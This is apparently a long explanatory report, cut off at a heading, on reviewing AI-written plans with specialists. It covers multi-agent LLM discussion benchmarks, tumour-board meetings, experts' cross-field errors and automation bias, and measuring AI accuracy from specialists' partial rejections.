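An organisation might try to avoid the habits of human meetings by having several AI systems discuss the answer. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduces HiddenBench, a test of whether groups of language models can solve hidden profiles.

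In one task, four village leaders must choose an evacuation route. They can cross a bridge to West City, take a tunnel to East Town, or go up to North Hill. Everyone knows that both towns have shelter ready and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One leader also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a fire has blocked the truck. The right choice is the driveway to North Hill.

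This task is closer to a cross-field error than the election task is, because its facts change one another's meaning, while the candidates' qualities simply add up. On its own, a high river or a release of water upstream may not close the bridge, but together they make crossing dangerous.

The researchers first tried three tasks on 96 people in groups of four. Group members could discuss for 15 minutes by chat, and each earned a dollar for a right answer and another if the whole group chose it. The researchers then gave the same tasks to groups of agents running OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and later tested 15 models on the full set of 65 tasks.

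| | Correct before discussion | Correct after discussion | Correct with all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, three tasks | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1, three tasks | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |
| 15 models, 65 tasks | 8.2% to 21.7%, depending on the model | 30.1% | 80.7% |

Among people, discussion closed just over half of the accuracy gap between having some of the facts and having all of them, compared with less than a third for GPT-4.1. The difficulty of the tasks also held people back, since they got about 40% of answers wrong even when they had all the facts.

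The models' average of 30.1% is no better than a random guess among three options. Their scores varied widely, with Gemini 2.5 Pro reaching 67.1%. Models that reasoned better alone did not reliably do better in groups. The newest models in the test date from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. GPT-4.1 also wrote 57 of the 65 tasks, and the researchers kept only tasks it usually solved with all the facts and rarely with only some of them.

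The models failed mainly because they did not bring up what they knew. When the researchers made each model disclose all its facts at the start, accuracy on a set of 18 tasks rose to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's experiment, by contrast, people who read a complete discussion usually kept to the wrong choice. A procedure that improves discussion between models may therefore do less for people who have already made up their minds.

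Milder remedies helped the models less, too. On the three original tasks, telling GPT-4.1 that group members had different information raised its score from 23.3% to 36.7%, and asking them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. Extending the discussion from 15 rounds to 20 lowered the score to 13.3%. Telling one of the four agents to dissent roughly doubled GPT-4.1's score but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%.

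Discussion helped larger groups less, raising GPT-4.1's accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven. The researchers used different tasks for different group sizes, and only five to seven for most sizes, so the tasks may explain part of the decline. Still, an organisation should not assume that a panel covering ten fields will work as well as one covering three.

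### Giving the discussion a structure

Li and colleagues then tried a short procedure that did not tell the models that their information differed. In the two-round *exchange* stage, each model shares one or two facts relevant to the decision and gives one reason why the leading option may be wrong. In the *decide* stage, each model summarises the strongest evidence and what remains uncertain, then votes.

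| Model, 18 tasks | Ordinary discussion | Exchange, then decide |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.7% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.3% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4.3% | 74.3% |

The gains are large, but they are measured against surprisingly low scores for ordinary discussion. Across all 65 tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.0% after ordinary discussion. If that score better reflects its ability, the procedure added about 18 points rather than 55. GPT-4.1 scored 32.1% on the 58 tasks for groups of four, and using that score would make its gain about 48 points rather than 76.

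The procedure also suits these tasks especially well. Most of them give each model one private fact, so asking for one or two relevant facts is almost the same as asking for all the private information. By contrast, a cardiologist knows thousands of things about the heart and has to work out which ones matter to the patient's joints. Asking for a reason the plan may be wrong would narrow the search, but it can't supply knowledge the cardiologist lacks.

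In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) have a program direct a discussion among models. After each message, every model reports the probability it assigns to each answer. From these reports and the transcript, the program estimates how uncertain the group is, how much its members disagree, whether the last message added evidence or repeated earlier information, how long the discussion has become, and whether the group has grown confident too early.

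The program then chooses whether to ask a model to challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement, provide a new fact, or, if the model has said little so far, share evidence. For challenges and explanations, it picks the model whose view differs most from the group's average. For new evidence, it picks the model that has spoken least, because that model is the most likely to have unshared facts.

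Before committing to a choice, the program tries each possible move from the same point in the discussion and scores the result. The *regret* of a move is how much worse it scores than the best alternative. The researchers set a limit on regret for each round, based on the program's choices in practice discussions. With 99 practice discussions and a target of 90%, for example, the limit would be the 90th-smallest regret. If new discussions resemble the practice ones, the regret of the program's choice has at least a 90% chance of staying within the limit. When the regret exceeds the limit, the program makes the best-scoring move instead.

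This gives a statistical guarantee about the program's choices but not about the group's final answer. The score rewards new evidence and agreement, for instance, and a group could do well on both while choosing the wrong option. The limit may also be loose if the program often chose badly in practice.

On HiddenBench, Consilience with a simple set of fixed rules averaged 83% across 12 models. Models that spoke in a fixed order averaged 26%, and models that received all the facts but did not discuss them averaged about 70%. For every model except the smallest, at least one version of Consilience beat the score the model got when it received all the facts without discussion. Babu and colleagues suggest that models may combine evidence better when it arrives in stages than all at once.

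The comparison may not be exact. Consilience's scores are all multiples of 1/45, while the other methods' scores fit the full set of 65 tasks, so the researchers may have tested Consilience on fewer tasks. The models given all the facts also had no chance to discuss them, so Consilience's advantage could come partly from the extra deliberation.

When the researchers removed one kind of move at a time, accuracy fell most when models that had said little were no longer asked for evidence. A human chair could easily ask quiet members for evidence, but could not try four versions of the next minute of a meeting and keep the best one.

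These tests also mostly give group members different facts rather than different expertise, because the members are usually all the same model. Consilience still worked when Babu and colleagues combined different models, but those models differed in general ability and reasoning style, not in professional training.

### Cancer team meetings

In a *multidisciplinary team meeting*, also called a tumour board, doctors from several fields agree on further tests or a treatment for a patient with cancer. A surgeon may favour an operation where colleagues would use drugs or radiation. These doctors differ both in expertise and in what they know about the patient, so their meetings resemble a panel reviewing an AI's treatment plan more closely than the experiments do.

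For *In Absentia* (2015), Hahlweg, Hoffmann and colleagues observed 15 such meetings at a university cancer centre in Hamburg. On average, 14 doctors attended and each patient was discussed for 4.5 minutes, which would give each doctor about 20 seconds if all spoke equally. The longest discussions averaged ten minutes per patient. The shortest averaged 16 seconds, in a meeting before prostate operations where four doctors discussed 55 patients in a quarter of an hour.

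In some meetings, doctors asked for one another's opinions and checked that they had understood, much as the receiver does in I-PASS. In others, only one or a few senior doctors took part. The observers described one exchange as "emotionally charged" after an oncologist made a suggestion about surgery. If such comments are unwelcome, specialists may keep quiet about problems they notice outside their own field.

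Senior doctors made the decisions, either alone or together, about equally often. A few decisions confirmed what the presenting doctor had settled before the meeting. Junior doctors played little part, and the observers did not see nurses join the discussion. A junior doctor or nurse might have spent more time with the patient than anyone else and known something the senior doctors did not.

Doctors rarely mentioned the patient's wishes, for example, and when they did, the wishes seldom affected the recommendation. Hahlweg and colleagues cite studies of meetings about digestive system cancers in which conflict with the patient's wishes was one of the main reasons doctors did not carry out a recommendation. In those cases, the agreed plan failed because of something the patient could have told the specialists.

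The study did not measure whether the recommendations were medically right, or how many useful facts went unmentioned. It also covered a single hospital, where the doctors knew researchers were watching. Hahlweg and colleagues described the evidence on the effects of these meetings as limited, although hospitals use them widely. The meetings' popularity is therefore not good evidence that they help specialists catch cross-field errors.

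Such meetings also use a lot of expert time. Together, the 15 meetings took about 128 hours of doctors' time for 168 patients, or 46 minutes per patient. Discussing 100 AI-written plans a day in the same way would take 76 hours of doctors' time, so a hospital would probably hold meetings for only some of them.

The hospital could hold meetings on plans that involve many fields or break one of the reviewers' written assumptions. It could also discuss a random sample of the other plans to estimate how many errors this selection misses. Meeting only when the separate reviewers disagree would skip many of the plans that most need discussion, because a cross-field error can leave every reviewer satisfied with their own part.

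## Do specialists recognise the limits of their own field?

A cardiologist who reviews an AI's whole treatment plan will reach parts that have little to do with cardiology. The helpful response is to say "this is outside my field", so that someone else checks those parts. But specialists may judge them anyway or assume that the AI got them right, and the organisation then receives a verdict that isn't based on relevant expertise.

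### Why an expert might not notice the boundary

Suppose an AI's plan attributes a patient's swollen ankles to heart failure and adds a diuretic. The cardiologist reviewing the plan sees this pattern every week and approves it. But the patient also takes pregabalin for nerve pain. Pregabalin can make ankles swell too, and lowering the dose might have been better. Even a careful cardiologist could miss this, because the problem looks like one from cardiology.

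*Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (Mars, 2026) offers a theory of why experts make mistakes in neighbouring fields. Through long practice, experts learn to recognise patterns at a glance, and within their own field these first impressions are usually right. Some problems in neighbouring fields look like familiar ones or share their vocabulary, but have different causes. Epidemiologists and financial analysts both talk about "transmission", for example, but a virus and a market panic spread by different mechanisms. Experts respond to the resemblance, and feel as certain of the wrong impression as they would of a right one.

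People tend to check their impressions when something feels unfamiliar. A question just outside an expert's field feels familiar, so the expert sees no reason to check. Experts who do stop to think will reason with the concepts of their own field, and may only build a better justification for the wrong answer. Other people make this worse by treating an expert's credentials as valid for nearby subjects, and an expert who admits doubt may lose standing.

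Mars therefore predicts that experts will do worse than people with no training on problems that look familiar but work differently, because novices feel unsure and proceed with care. Only a real expert can make this mistake, whereas ordinary overconfidence can affect anyone.

Mars expects the error to be most common when two fields share a vocabulary, someone wants an immediate answer, and feedback comes late or not at all. Reviewers of medical plans could easily work under all three conditions. A rheumatologist whose prescription injures a patient's kidneys may never hear about it if a kidney specialist treats the injury. *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009) likewise concludes that the quality of an intuitive judgement depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had a chance to learn its regularities.

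### How well earlier experiments support the theory

Mars's paper contains no new data, and some of the studies it cites tested something else.

"Overseeing a Generalist AI with Specialist Reviewers" relies heavily on an experiment by Pamela Hinds (1999) to support the claim that experts cannot feel the difference between a real pattern and a misleading resemblance. But Hinds studied how well people predict beginners' performance. According to OpenSesame, a company that sells online training, participants estimated how long someone who had never used a mobile phone would take to learn tasks such as saving and erasing a voicemail. Experts underestimated the time. They had forgotten how hard their own subject is for others, which is a different mistake from misjudging someone else's subject.

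Mars also cites Philip Tetlock's finding that experts' political and economic forecasts were barely better than chance. Such events are hard for anyone to predict, so poor forecasts do not show that the experts had gone outside their field. The paper's main case study is the 2008 financial crisis, before which physicists and mathematicians had used methods from physics to build models of markets. Mars points out that novices would not have built those models, but this does not show that novices would have judged the risks better.

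*Effect of physician disclosure of specialty bias on patient trust* examined what happens when surgeons tell patients about their bias towards surgery. But Mars cites it as showing that surgeons and internists make different recommendations for identical cases.

### Specialists who recommend their own treatment

Other research does show that specialists favour the treatments they provide. *Comparison of recommendations by urologists and radiation oncologists* (2000) surveyed 504 urologists, who operate on prostate cancer, and 559 radiation oncologists, who treat it with radiation. For one common type of patient, 93% of the urologists preferred surgery, while 72% of the radiation oncologists considered the two treatments equivalent.

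The same thing happens with real patients. *Two Specialists, Two Recommendations* (Delaney, Sisco-Taylor and colleagues, 2022) studied 108 men who had seen both a urologist and a radiation oncologist about the same cancer. Surgery made up 79% of the urologists' recommendations, and radiation made up 68% of the radiation oncologists'. The two specialists' advice matched for only 33 of the men. Many of the mismatches were partial, with the urologist recommending surgery and the radiation oncologist calling either treatment appropriate.

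Self-interest probably does not explain all of this. University of Utah Health's *When Doctors Admit Bias, Patients Are More Likely to Trust Them* (2016) cites a survey in which 79% of male surgeons said they would choose surgery if they had the disease themselves, and 92% of radiation oncologists said they would choose radiation. The specialists also do not seem to disagree much about the facts, since both groups in the 2000 survey reported giving patients similar estimates of the risk of complications. They may weigh the same facts differently, or people who believe in surgery may be more likely to become surgeons.

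These studies support only part of Mars's theory. Choosing between surgery and radiation requires a judgement about another field's treatment, and specialists seem to lean towards their own. But both treatments are reasonable for many of these patients, so preferring one is not an error. None of the studies compared specialists with novices. Specialists also disagree less when a case is clearer. In *Radiotherapy after Radical Prostatectomy*, radiation oncologists were on average 27 percentage points more likely than urologists to recommend radiation after surgery, but both groups commonly recommended it for patients with several signs of high risk.

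When an organisation reviews an AI's plans, the verdict could therefore depend on which specialist it chooses. A urologist might approve a plan for surgery without comment, while a radiation oncologist might ask why it does not mention radiation.

### Signs that experts sense their limits

Some evidence suggests that experts know more about their limits than Mars's theory allows. In *The Curse of Expertise* (2016), which shares its main title with Hinds's paper, people rated how well they could explain various things and then tried to explain them. More educated people generally judged their own understanding accurately, but they overrated it on topics related to what they had studied. If specialists behave the same way, the cardiologist would be most overconfident about the heart, where split review relies on the cardiologist most.

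In *Expertise with unfamiliar objects is flexible to changes in task*, fingerprint experts and novices searched sets of fingerprints and of upside-down faces. Both groups took about 11 seconds on the fingerprints. On the faces, novices took about the same time, but experts slowed down to almost 22 seconds. This looks like the caution that Mars says experts lack outside their field. However, Mars's theory is about boundaries that are hard to see, and the difference between a face and a fingerprint is obvious.

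Studies differ on whether doctors feel less sure when they are wrong. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment on chest X-rays in which both radiologists and physicians from other specialties were more confident in their correct diagnoses than in their wrong ones. But in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians' confidence did not follow the accuracy of the AI system advising them, although they diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when the system was right and 40.0% when it was wrong.

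Doctors in ordinary practice also sometimes fail to recognise the limits of their expertise, like the primary care clinicians who did not contact an appropriate expert. But that study counted only errors, so it cannot show how often doctors recognise that they need help.

The evidence suggests that experts often notice an obvious boundary of their field, and are most at risk of error when a problem from another field resembles one of their own. Some cross-field errors are likely to involve such problems. The evidence does not establish the stronger claim that experts do worse than novices just outside their field.

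### Following an AI that is wrong

The opposite failure has stronger experimental support. Gaube and colleagues tested 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant diagnosed eight cases with written advice, which was wrong in two of them. The researchers labelled the advice as coming from either an AI or an experienced radiologist, although human experts had prepared all of it.

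| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a wrong diagnosis whenever the advice was wrong | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| Rejected all the wrong advice | 28.3% | 17.3% |

More than a quarter of the radiologists were misled every time, and the proportion was higher among the physicians with less relevant training. No group worked without advice, so some of these doctors might have made the same mistakes alone. Labelling the advice as coming from an AI made no detectable difference to accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but they followed it just as often. An organisation therefore can't find out how much its reviewers rely on an AI by asking them what they think of it.

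Experience reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, even within a specialist's own field. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
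|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the AI's suggestions were correct, so a test that used only correct suggestions would have missed the difference between them. The AI was simulated, and a real product might be wrong much less often. But a generalist AI that is usually right would build trust in the same way the first ten mammograms did.

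Training in using AI may not prevent this either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate an AI's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases.

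| | Recommendations without planted errors | Errors planted in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If the physicians did equally well on those, the reasoning score on the other three fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read a wrong recommendation may have been larger.

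The Pakistani trial was small and used fictitious cases and a model that is now old. Both groups had AI advice, so the trial compares wrong advice with right advice and has no baseline without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, describes a study of 223 healthcare professionals that had such a baseline, and wrong AI advice pushed accuracy below it. The Pakistani trial also varied the quality of the advice rather than the distance between a case and the physician's specialty, so it didn't test whether reviewers are easier to mislead outside their own field. They might be, since the same review reports that non-specialists and trainees agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer more when advice is harder to check.

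Reviewers may be less misled by an AI's mistakes if they form their own view first. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-ray images before they saw the AI's feedback. When the feedback was wrong, their accuracy fell by 4.8 percentage points, or 9.6 among students. These drops are much smaller than those in the mammogram study, but the tasks were different, so the order may not explain the gap. If it does, specialists have another reason to write down their own choices and assumptions before they see the AI's.

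### When deferring gives the better answer

Doctors also lose accuracy when they ignore an AI that is right. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners looking for early cancer in the oesophagus disregarded correct suggestions and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some of 50 physicians access to a language model. Those physicians scored 76% and the others 74%, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians with access would have done better on those cases by trusting it more.

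Doctors with less specialised training may gain the most from AI advice that comes with an explanation. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave physicians only correct advice. Marking the relevant area on the X-ray raised accuracy by 5.7% among internal and emergency physicians. The gain among radiologists was 3.4%, which could be due to chance. The experiment couldn't show whether the same marks would make wrong advice more persuasive.

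The GPQA test gives a historical measure of how well a capable person can check an answer in someone else's field. Rein and colleagues (2023) had specialists write 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Other people who had or were studying for a doctorate in the same field answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, although they had full access to the web and spent more than half an hour on a typical question. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. The outsiders would score 34% if they knew the answers to 12% of the questions and guessed the rest.

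At the time, a system based on GPT-4 scored 39%. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.9% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that experts answered correctly and most outsiders did not. An outsider who replaced such a model's answers with their own would make most of them worse.

GPQA probably understates what outside reviewers can do. It used questions meant to be unanswerable by web search, and the outsiders had to find answers rather than check proposed ones. Each question also belongs to a single field, so the test does not directly measure how well reviewers catch errors between fields. But it shows that intelligence, effort and a search engine are poor substitutes for training in the field.

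Deferring is therefore often sensible for a reviewer who must give an answer, but it means the reviewer approves the plan without checking it.

### Letting reviewers decline

An organisation can reduce both failures by offering a third verdict, "outside my field", alongside approval and rejection. The reviewer should give a separate verdict on each part of the plan and on each interaction between parts, because a single verdict on the whole plan would hide which parts nobody had checked. The organisation can also use these verdicts as data about the AI's performance.

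Mars's theory distinguishes two ways an AI system made of specialised modules could go wrong. The system may send a question to the wrong module, for example by treating "How does the net handle sudden increases in load?" as a question about computer networks when the user is asking about fishing. Or it may have no suitable module and pick the nearest one. These examples are hypothetical, but a hospital can make the same mistakes when it assigns reviewers. If one specialist declines a question, the hospital can send it to another. If every specialist declines it, the hospital knows it needs someone else.

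A general disclaimer is less useful than a record of which questions went unchecked. In a study of bias disclosure, 447 men watched an actor playing a surgeon describe surgery and radiation. Of those who heard the surgeon admit a bias towards surgery, 74% chose surgery, compared with 64% of those who did not. The first group was more likely to recognise the bias, but the admission also made the surgeon seem more trustworthy, according to University of Utah Health. A manager who reads "I am not a kidney specialist, but this looks fine" might likewise be more reassured than warned. That is less likely if the reviewer records the kidney question as unchecked.

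If reviewers are allowed to decline questions, those who are busy or afraid of blame might turn down some they could have answered. The organisation could check for this by occasionally giving them a question from their own field whose answer it already knows.

### Referees of interdisciplinary research

Scientific journals and funding agencies face a similar problem when a paper or proposal draws on several fields and each referee knows only some of them. Most research on this measures referees' scores and decisions rather than how many errors they catch.

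Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, randomly assigned medical researchers to evaluate grant proposals at different distances from their own expertise. The reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own field. They may see more faults in work they understand well, in which case an outsider's approval is weaker evidence that the work is sound. But Danielle Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found that reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health favoured applications related to their own research, and were also better at judging the quality of those applications. Familiarity seems to give reviewers better information in both settings, but it does not always make them stricter.

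Interdisciplinary proposals may also face too many objections. *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success* (Bromham, Dinnage and Hua, 2016) examined five years of applications to a major Australian research programme and found that the more widely a proposal ranged across fields, the less likely it was to receive funding. Referees might have judged each proposal by the standards of their own discipline, but the wider-ranging proposals might also have been weaker. Under split review, each additional specialist is another person who can reject a sound plan. If five reviewers each independently reject 10% of sound plans, 41% of sound plans will receive at least one rejection.

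Adding a referee with the missing expertise can help. *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo et al., 2007) reports a randomised trial at a Spanish medical journal in which papers improved more when a statistician joined the usual reviewers. The editors knew in advance which expertise to add, but a hospital reviewing an AI's plan may not.

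## Can specialists' partial verdicts measure and train an AI?

A specialist who doesn't know the right answer to a question may still know that a particular answer is wrong. A cardiologist, for example, can often rule out heart disease without knowing what is making the patient ill. Machine learning researchers call a verdict that one option is wrong a *complementary label*. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) use these labels to measure and improve AI systems on questions that no single expert can answer, in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026.

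### From rejections to an accuracy score

The method works on multiple-choice questions where exactly one option is right and each option belongs to a different field. For example, a hospital might have questions that each describe a patient and ask whether the cause of the symptoms lies in the heart, the lungs, the kidneys or the nerves. For each question, a program picks one of the four specialists at random and asks only whether the cause lies in their field. If the specialist says yes, the hospital has the right answer, and if not, it has a complementary label, which rules out one option.

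The AI answers the same questions separately. The specialists don't need to see its answers, so a persuasive mistake by the AI cannot mislead them, and the hospital can reuse their verdicts to test other systems.

The simplest score would be *q*, the share of rejected options that the AI avoided, but it is too generous because an AI can avoid a rejected option and still be wrong. If the AI blames the lungs when the cause is in the heart, only the lung specialist's rejection exposes the mistake, and the AI still gets credit for avoiding the options that the kidney and nerve specialists rejected.

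Let *A* be the AI's accuracy and *K* the number of options. A right answer always avoids the rejected option. A wrong answer avoids it with probability (*K* − 2)/(*K* − 1), because the rejected option is equally likely to be any of the *K* − 1 wrong ones. Therefore

*q* = *A* + (1 − *A*) × (*K* − 2)/(*K* − 1),

which rearranges to

*A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2).

If there are four options and the AI avoids 93% of the rejected ones, its accuracy is 3 × 0.93 − 2 = 0.79, or 79%. Random guessing would avoid 75% of them, which gives an accuracy of 25%.

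Correcting a score for missed errors requires knowing how often errors are caught. Here that rate is known because the option the hospital checks is chosen at random, which gives each rejection a one in *K* − 1 chance of exposing a wrong answer.

### How many verdicts it takes

A rejection carries less information than a right answer, so the hospital needs *n*꜀ = (1 + (*K* − 2)/*A*) × *n*ₒ rejections to match the precision of *n*ₒ questions with known answers.

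| | AI is right 80% of the time | AI is right 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 options | 3.5 rejections per known answer | 11 |
| 16 options | 18.5 | 71 |

With 16 options, even an AI that is always wrong avoids 93.3% of the rejected options. Accuracies from 0% to 100% therefore correspond to values of *q* between 93.3% and 100%, so the formula multiplies any random error in *q* by 15.

Estimation is much easier with four options. With 1,000 rejections and a *q* of 0.93, the usual approximation gives a 95% margin of about ±5 percentage points. Yin and colleagues also prove a more cautious bound that doesn't rely on this approximation. Here, that bound gives a margin of about ±10 points.

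The hospital will also collect some right answers, because a quarter of the questions will go to the specialist whose field contains the cause. Yin and colleagues combine the two kinds of verdict in two ways. The *inverse-variance weighted estimator* averages the accuracy scores from the two kinds and gives more weight to the less variable score. With 100 right answers, 300 rejections and an AI that is right about 80% of the time, the standard error is 4.0 points for the right answers alone and 4.3 for the rejections alone. Weighting the scores 54% and 46% reduces the standard error to 2.9 points. The best weights depend on the accuracy being measured, so the hospital has to start with a rough estimate of it.

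The *maximum-likelihood estimator* gives the accuracy that makes both sets of results most probable together. With large samples, the two methods give almost the same answer.

Using both kinds of verdict considerably reduces the number of questions needed. By the same formulas, a hospital with four specialists and an AI that is right 80% of the time would need about 2.2 questions to replace each known answer. With 16 specialists and 20% accuracy, it would need about 13 instead of 71. In the second case, about four-fifths of the information would come from the one question in 16 that gets a yes.

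### Tests on questions with known answers

Yin and colleagues simulated all the specialists in their experiments. They used existing sets of questions with known answers and generated the verdicts that perfect specialists would have given.

They first tried the method on four sets of exam questions, where they could compare each estimate with the AI's accuracy on the whole set. Estimates from a few hundred right answers were off by 1.9 points on average. Adding rejections with the weighted estimator reduced the average error to 1.4 points. Estimates from rejections alone were much less stable. On a set with ten options per question, three estimates, each made from 300 rejections, had a standard deviation of 12.5 points, compared with 1.7 points for estimates made from the same number of right answers.

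Two other tests came closer to divided expertise. In one, an AI had to identify a company's industry from its Japanese financial report, with each of 16 industries representing a different analyst's field. In the other, it sorted abstracts of medical papers by type of disease. The table shows the estimated accuracy, with the average standard deviation the researchers calculated for each run.

| Verdicts used | 496 financial reports | 3,269 financial reports | Medical abstracts |
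|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 19.4% ± 7.1 | 21.7% ± 2.9 | 70.4% ± 1.0 |
| Rejections only | 10.8% ± 16.5 | 26.6% ± 5.9 | 68.8% ± 1.1 |
| Weighted combination | 18.0% ± 6.5 | 22.6% ± 2.6 | 69.7% ± 0.7 |

If 16 analysts shared 496 reports at random, they would confirm about 31 industries and reject about 465, which fits the published standard deviations. The rejections reduced the uncertainty only from 7.1 points to 6.5. By the formula, about seven more confirmations would have reduced it as much. Rejections helped more with the medical abstracts, partly because the AI was right more often.

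These results confirm that the formulas work when every verdict is correct, but they do not show how accurate real specialists' verdicts would be. A single expert could also have answered many of the questions. Yin and colleagues call the experiments a proof of concept and say that collecting tasks beyond any expert would have cost too much.

### Using rejections to improve an AI

Yin and colleagues then used rejections as a training signal to improve a *workflow*, a series of prompts and steps for a model to follow, without retraining a language model. They used two programs, ADAS and AFlow, that repeatedly propose a workflow, score it on a small set of questions and use the scores to guide the next proposal. The researchers replaced the usual score, which requires knowing the right answers, with either *q* or the accuracy calculated from it.

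| Accuracy of the chosen workflow | ADAS, guided by *q* | ADAS, guided by calculated accuracy | AFlow, guided by *q* | AFlow, guided by calculated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA science questions | 47.2% | 42.4% | 47.2% | 47.2% |
| Mathematics questions | 88.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% | 86.8% |
| Medical abstracts | 61.6% | 67.8% | 68.5% | 68.9% |

Both programs found workflows that did better than seven designed by people. On the medical abstracts, for example, ADAS found a workflow that lists the medical principles in the abstract and then uses them to choose a category. The researchers reported the better of the results from the two scores, which somewhat favours the search programs. They did not compare these searches with ones guided by right answers, so the experiment cannot show how much the weaker signal reduced performance.

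The formula does not change which workflow scores highest on a given set of verdicts, so the differences of up to six points between the two scores must come from how the programs use the size of a score, or from chance variation between searches. Yin and colleagues instead attribute the differences to noise, which the formula multiplies. Each search scored its workflows on only 88 to 120 questions, so chance may also explain part of their advantage over the workflows designed by people.

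### Learning from real people's rejections

Developers can also train a model directly on rejections, and researchers have tried this with real people's verdicts. For *CLImage*, Wang, Mai and colleagues (2023) showed crowd workers small photographs, each with four randomly chosen labels, and asked them to pick one that did not apply. Between 2.8% and 5.2% of the rejections were wrong, depending on the set of images. These rates are low partly because even random rejections would be wrong only 10% of the time with ten categories.

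| Labels used for training, ten categories | Best accuracy on new images |
|---|---|
| Right answers | 83% |
| Flawless rejections generated by a computer | 64% |
| Workers' rejections, 3.9% of them wrong | 38% |

When Wang and colleagues removed the wrong rejections, most of the gap between the last two rows disappeared. A small share of mistakes can therefore ruin much of what a model learns from rejections.

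The workers also rejected "airplane" and "automobile" more often than other labels. *Learning with Biased Complementary Labels* (2017) had anticipated this kind of bias, on the grounds that people who don't know a category well tend to reject ones they know better. Yin and colleagues' protocol avoids the problem because a program chooses which option each specialist judges.

Training on randomly chosen rejections becomes much harder as the number of options grows. *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes* (Mai, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard methods reached about 6% accuracy with 100 image categories. The researchers raised this to 46% by sorting the images into groups of similar-looking images and offering the same four labels for every image in a group. A rejection then also hints at the image's group.

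That uneven choice of labels violates the assumption behind the accuracy formula. An organisation with many specialists might therefore need two sets of verdicts, one collected at random to measure the AI and another more selectively to train it.

### When specialists make mistakes

Yin and colleagues acknowledge that specialists may give biased or uncertain answers, but they do not calculate how this affects the estimated accuracy. The following calculation, which is not from their paper, assumes 1,000 questions with four options each, an AI that is right on 80% of them, and specialists who wrongly reject their own option 20% of the time. It also assumes that the specialists' mistakes are unrelated to the AI's.

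The program sends 250 of the questions to the specialist whose option is right. The specialist wrongly rejects that option on 50 of them. The AI had chosen it on 40 of those 50, so those 40 correct answers are marked wrong. The other 750 questions go to specialists whose options are wrong, and they correctly reject those options.

| | Rejections | AI avoided the rejected option |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist rejects a wrong option | 750 | 700 |
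| Specialist rejects the right option | 50 | 10 |
| Total | 800 | 710 |

This makes *q* 710/800, or 0.8875. The formula then gives an accuracy of 3 × 0.8875 − 2 = 0.6625, so an AI that is right 80% of the time appears to be right about 66% of the time.

Accuracy on the 200 remaining questions, where the specialist said yes, would still come out at 80%. A hospital that compared the two scores would notice that something was wrong, but it might suspect nothing if it looked only at the weighted average of about 74%.

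Specialists can also claim questions that belong to another field. If they did so for 30 of the 750 questions and made no other mistakes, the score from rejections would still be 80%, but the AI would agree with only 202 of their 280 yes answers, or 72%. Both kinds of mistake make the AI look worse than it is, and specialists who misjudge what their field covers could make either.

### Answers that need two fields

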